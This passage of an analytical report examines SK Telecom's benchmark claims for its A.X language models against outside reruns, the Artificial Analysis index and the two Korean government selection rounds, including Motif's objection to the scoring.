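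The 83.9 also comes from a different calculation than the 32.2. To get the 32.2, SK Telecom seems to have averaged each model's scores and then compared the averages. The 83.9 seems to be the average of the gains on each test. Across all 14 tests, the second method would give an improvement of about 370%, almost entirely because K1 scored 1.0 on Apex.

Three tests (Apex, its easier companion Apex-shortlist, and AA-LCR) account for nearly half of the 18.2 points. Scores on the three Korean tests rose by 13.3 points on average. In the technical report, SK Telecom says only that K2 gained more than 30 points "on some benchmarks", which is correct.

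K1's scores also changed when SK Telecom retested it for the comparison. AA-LCR fell from 36.0 to 26.0 and the scientific programming test SciCode from 32.4 to 24.1, while KoBALT rose from 48.8 to 51.0 and GPQA Diamond from 74.0 to 76.4. Unless the company had changed the model, shifts of eight or ten points must come mostly from how it ran the tests. The changes don't all favour K2, and its average gain would still be about 17 points if K1's original scores were used for the tests that SK Telecom ran both times.

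### How current were the rivals?

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, 14 months before A.X 4.0. It was still the standard model in ChatGPT in July 2025, so it was a reasonable comparison that customers would understand. But OpenAI already had stronger models, such as o3, so beating GPT-4o did not make A.X 4.0 as good as the best models at the time.

The choice of comparison models matters more for A.X 3.1. SK Telecom compared it with EXAONE 3.5, although LG AI Research published EXAONE 4.0 in the same month, which may have been too late to include. The main table also has Qwen2.5-32B instead of the newer Qwen3-32B, which is harder to explain because SK Telecom included Qwen3-8B in the table for its smaller model, A.X 3.1 Light. Even with its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B beat A.X 3.1 Light on KMMLU (63.5 to 61.7), KMMLU-Redux and KMMLU-Pro. A.X 3.1 Light had a clear lead on only one Korean knowledge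 test, CLIcK. A.X 3.1 might also have had fewer wins on Korean tests if the table had included Qwen3-32B.

K2's rivals are much more recent, but they are all open-weight models. There seem to be no published KMMLU-Pro or CLIcK scores for the current top models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these tests can't show whether K2 is better at Korean than they are. CLIcK may not show this even with those scores, because a score of 91.6 already leaves little room for a better model to stand out.

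## What outside tests and leaderboards found

Some A.X scores on other websites are copies of SK Telecom's own, though they look like independent results. Hugging Face, the site where SK Telecom publishes its models, runs leaderboards for popular tests, and A.X K1 appears on them. *Add evaluation results*, the request that put it there, used the numbers from K1's download page. SaylorTwift, who works for Hugging Face, submitted the request, and the model's maintainer accepted it because the numbers matched, without anyone running the model. *EXL3 Quants of skt/A.X-3.1*, ArtusDev's page of compressed copies of A.X 3.1, lists a KMMLU score of 69.2, which is also SK Telecom's figure and is labeled "self-reported".

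Outsiders have run their own tests on A.X 3.1, A.X K1 and A.X K2. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Korean benchmarks for A.X 4.0, the model SK Telecom says beats GPT-4o.

### Reruns of the Korean tests

The best check is on K1. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran it with reasoning turned on and analysed its answers to 7,340 questions, 99% of those in CLIcK, KMMLU-Pro and KMMLU-Redux. It got 77.1% right and 1,681 questions wrong. SK Telecom's scores on the three tests average 76.0%, weighted by the number of questions. SK Telecom therefore didn't inflate K1's scores overall, but the paper gives only a total for K1, so a high result on one test could offset a low one on another.

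K1 also did better than the other two Korean models in the study, LG's K-EXAONE (74.7%) and Upstage's Solar Open (69.1%). The study is not fully independent. Three of its six authors work at the data company Datumo, and one of them has an email address at SelectStar, which Star News Korea (2026) lists as a member of SK Telecom's consortium. This connection probably didn't affect the findings much, since the paper's other results are unflattering to K1.

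The check on A.X 3.1 is much weaker. A user shrank the model from 64.6 to 20.5 gigabytes by storing most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers, then ran five of SK Telecom's tests using the company's method. The compressed model scored 67.1 on KMMLU and 77.0 on CLIcK, according to a page at the model-hosting company FriendliAI, compared with SK Telecom's 69.7 and 77.1 for the full model. The KMMLU gap is too large to be chance on a test of that size, but compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The user copied the full model's scores from SK Telecom's page instead of measuring them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from compression. A KMMLU score of 67.1 would still put A.X 3.1 first in SK Telecom's table.

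SK Telecom's scores for its rivals hold up well. An Gwang-seop (2026), in *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*, a column by an adjunct professor at Sejong University, compared the technical reports of SK Telecom, LG and Upstage. The three companies had tested some of the same foreign models without seeing each other's results:

| Model and test | SK Telecom's score | Another company's score |
|---|---|---|
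| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, KMMLU-Pro | 78.8 | 78.9 (Upstage) |
| GLM-5.1, KMMLU-Pro | 76.5 | 75.8 (LG) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, KMMLU-Pro | 78.4 | 77.4 (LG) |
| GLM-5.1, CLIcK | 88.8 | 88.7 (LG) |

SK Telecom's figures for these models are no lower than the others, which suggests that it did not handicap the models to make K2 look good. An also noticed that SK Telecom capped Qwen3.5's output at 65,536 tokens, while allowing other models at least 128,000, and marked answers that hit the cap as wrong. The lower cap doesn't seem to have hurt Qwen3.5's score on KMMLU-Pro.

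An found one larger gap, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GLM-5.1's developer reported a score of 31.0, while SK Telecom measured 28.0. An concludes that developers' scores for their own models deserve less trust. One example is weak evidence for that, but K2's Korean scores also come from its own developer, and none of the comparisons above covers them.

### Harder questions about the same facts

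*KLEAR*'s main purpose was to find out why models fail on Korean questions. Its team had GPT-5.4 sort the 7,340 questions by what it takes to answer them, and it classified 61% as pure recall. An example of a recall question is how many justices sit on the Constitutional Court (nine). A more demanding question quotes an old text on the duties of the king's chancellor and asks which policy fits it. To answer, the model has to know two opposed systems of royal government and choose between them. A good score on these tests is therefore mainly evidence that a model knows facts about Korea, and weaker evidence that it can use them.

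The team then had GPT-5.5 write new questions that draw on the same facts as existing ones but are harder to work out. Human annotators checked them and kept 287. In 78 of these, the model must judge whether a single rule applies to the case, and in the other 209 it must decide which of several competing rules applies.

| Model | One rule (78 questions) | Competing rules (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
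| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 60.3% |
| K-EXAONE | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| A.X K1 | 56.4% | 37.3% |
| Solar Open | 41.0% | 28.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6% | 23.4% |

K1's accuracy falls more than any other model's between the two columns. The same thing happens in a small subset where both kinds of question rest on the same facts, with K1 dropping from 51.7% to 21.7%. Reasoning is only part of the problem. When Kim, Kang and colleagues supplied the relevant facts, K1 scored at least 83% on the first kind of question and at least 62% on the second, so it had also been missing a good deal of knowledge.

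The team built almost all the new questions from ones that at least two of the three Korean models had already got wrong, which puts those models at a disadvantage. The results therefore can't show how far K1 trails the foreign models on Korean questions in general. The comparison with K-EXAONE is fairer because the selection worked against both models. K-EXAONE got 12 more of the 287 questions right than K1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

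### Mathematics exams and competitions

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models, none of them an A.X model, on all 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. They typed up the questions within two hours of their release in November 2025, so no model could have trained on them. The exam may be too easy to separate the best models, since GPT-5 models got full marks in some settings and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, scored 95.7 out of 100.

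Yu Seon-hui (2026) reports in *SKT A.X K2, 국제수학올림피아드 금메달 기준 넘었다···글로벌 AI와 어깨 나란히* that K2 shared the top score for AIME 2026, an American school competition, on the leaderboard of MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. This fits the high mathematics scores in SK Telecom's tables. But the competition takes place in February, months before K2's release, so its problems could have reached the training data. The article also reports that K2 scored 29 out of 42 on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but that figure comes from SK Telecom.

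### Artificial Analysis: 35, then 9

Artificial Analysis scores models from many companies on its Intelligence Index, which is not a test of Korean. Version 4.1.1, from August 2026, combined results from nine parts into a single score. The parts included office work from real occupations, banking tasks that require software tools, command-line tasks, long documents and factual accuracy.

Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, reports scores for four Korean models. Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, scored highest of the four with 47 and ranked tenth in the world. Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. Motif has only about 30 people, according to An.

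K2 scored below the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 on the index but easily beats it on all three Korean tests in SK Telecom's table. Three days earlier, An had listed Kimi-K2.6 at 44.2, about nine points above K2's later score. Both results can be right, because knowing Korean law and history doesn't help much with a coding job in English.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's page on A.X K2 showed a score of 9, down from 35. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed most of the tests in version 5.0.1 of its index, not because K2 had become worse. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1, HLE-Diamond replaced the ordinary Humanity's Last Exam, and the index added tests of scientific research, business software and professional documents. Other models' scores were lower too. The median for large open-weight models was 23, while several of the better ones had scored in the forties on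 the older index. A lower score would show a decline in K2 only if both scores came from the same version.

The score of 9 is still poor, well below the median on the same tests. K2 also wrote 140 million tokens on them, 35% more than the median of 104 million. Tokenizers produce similar token counts for the same English text, so most of the excess must be extra text. If K2 is as wordy in Korean, the extra length will offset much of what its tokenizer saves.

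K2's best outside result is on τ²-Bench Telecom, where a model plays a phone company's support agent and helps a simulated customer. Artificial Analysis measured K2 at 98.0, the highest score in SK Telecom's table. But GLM-5.1 reached 97.7 and three other models scored 95 or more, so the test barely distinguishes good models any more. An points out that the index had already switched to the successor, τ³-Bench, when SK Telecom chose to report the older test. Alongside it, SK Telecom also published K2's score of 9.3 on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web. That was the lowest score of the seven models tested.

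### The government's two rounds

K1 and K2 have also been through two rounds of the government's sovereign AI project. In January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT judged five teams on benchmarks (40 points), expert opinion (35) and user opinion (25), according to The Asia Business Daily. Digital Today reports that 10 of the benchmark points came from a test by the National Information Society Agency, a government body. SK Telecom says K1 scored 9.2 of those 10 and tied for first with LG. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG had the highest overall score, 90.2, and that the five teams averaged 79.7. Naver Cloud and NC AI were cut, and Motif joined later.

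The second round, in August, kept the 40/35/25 split but gave 25 of the benchmark points to the Artificial Analysis index and 15 to the agency's test. Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, has the full results:

| Part (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
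| Information Society Agency test (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Heads of AI startups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom won, but not on benchmarks. On the two benchmark parts together it had 22.2 points, behind Motif (24.6) and Upstage (22.7).

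The agency's test is the closest thing to an outside test of K2's Korean. It covers eight areas, including knowledge, Korean, mathematics and safety, and K2 did well in the first two. The agency keeps the test confidential, which makes leakage less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the results. K2's overall lead means very little, because Upstage had the higher raw score, 732.4 to 728.7, and fell 0.1 points behind only when the ministry converted the scores to a 15-point scale.

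The other parts assessed more than the model. Ten experts read each team's documents and questioned the team about its strategy, achievements and expected benefit to the country. The users, 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public, tried each team's website and rated it from one to five. The public's average rating was 3.79 for LG, 3.77 for SK Telecom and 2.85 for Motif.

### Motif's objection

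Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results. LG would have been eliminated instead if only benchmarks had counted. Money Today calculated that first and fourth place were 5.0 points apart in the user evaluation, 4.0 in the benchmarks and 2.4 in the expert evaluation.

Motif objected that users who know which company made a model may favour famous companies. It asked the ministry to explain why its lead on the index had disappeared in the user ratings, and to publish the detailed scores. The ministry published them once the other teams agreed. It replied that it had settled the criteria with the teams beforehand and that nobody had objected to the final version. It had also checked the raters for conflicts of interest, but that check does not address bias from brand recognition.

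The complaint is reasonable, and hiding the company names would have been a simple way to address it. But brand probably doesn't explain the whole gap in user scores. Upstage is also a startup, and users gave it 18.1 points, close to SK Telecom's 19.1 and far above Motif's 14.1. But Upstage is better known than Motif, and users may also have been rating how well the websites worked.

There is a good case for giving benchmarks more weight, because the index puts every model through the same tests, an outside company runs them, and well-known developers get no advantage. For this reason, An starts with the index before turning to the companies' own tables. But the index leaves out much of what the project is for. A member of a subcommittee of the National AI Strategy Committee told Kim that such indexes are useful for quick comparisons but can't fully assess how well a model carries out real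 work. SK Telecom made a similar argument after coming third, adding that cost and stability in use matter too. Money Today reports that the evaluation was also meant to reward practical usability and contributions to Korea's AI industry. The index also has no Korean in it, so it can't be enough for a project that is supposed to produce a Korean model.

SK Telecom, Upstage and LG have advanced to the next stage of the National Representative AI project. SK Telecom said it would concentrate on results the whole Korean AI industry can use, An Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports talk of restructuring the project because the leading foreign models are advancing so quickly.
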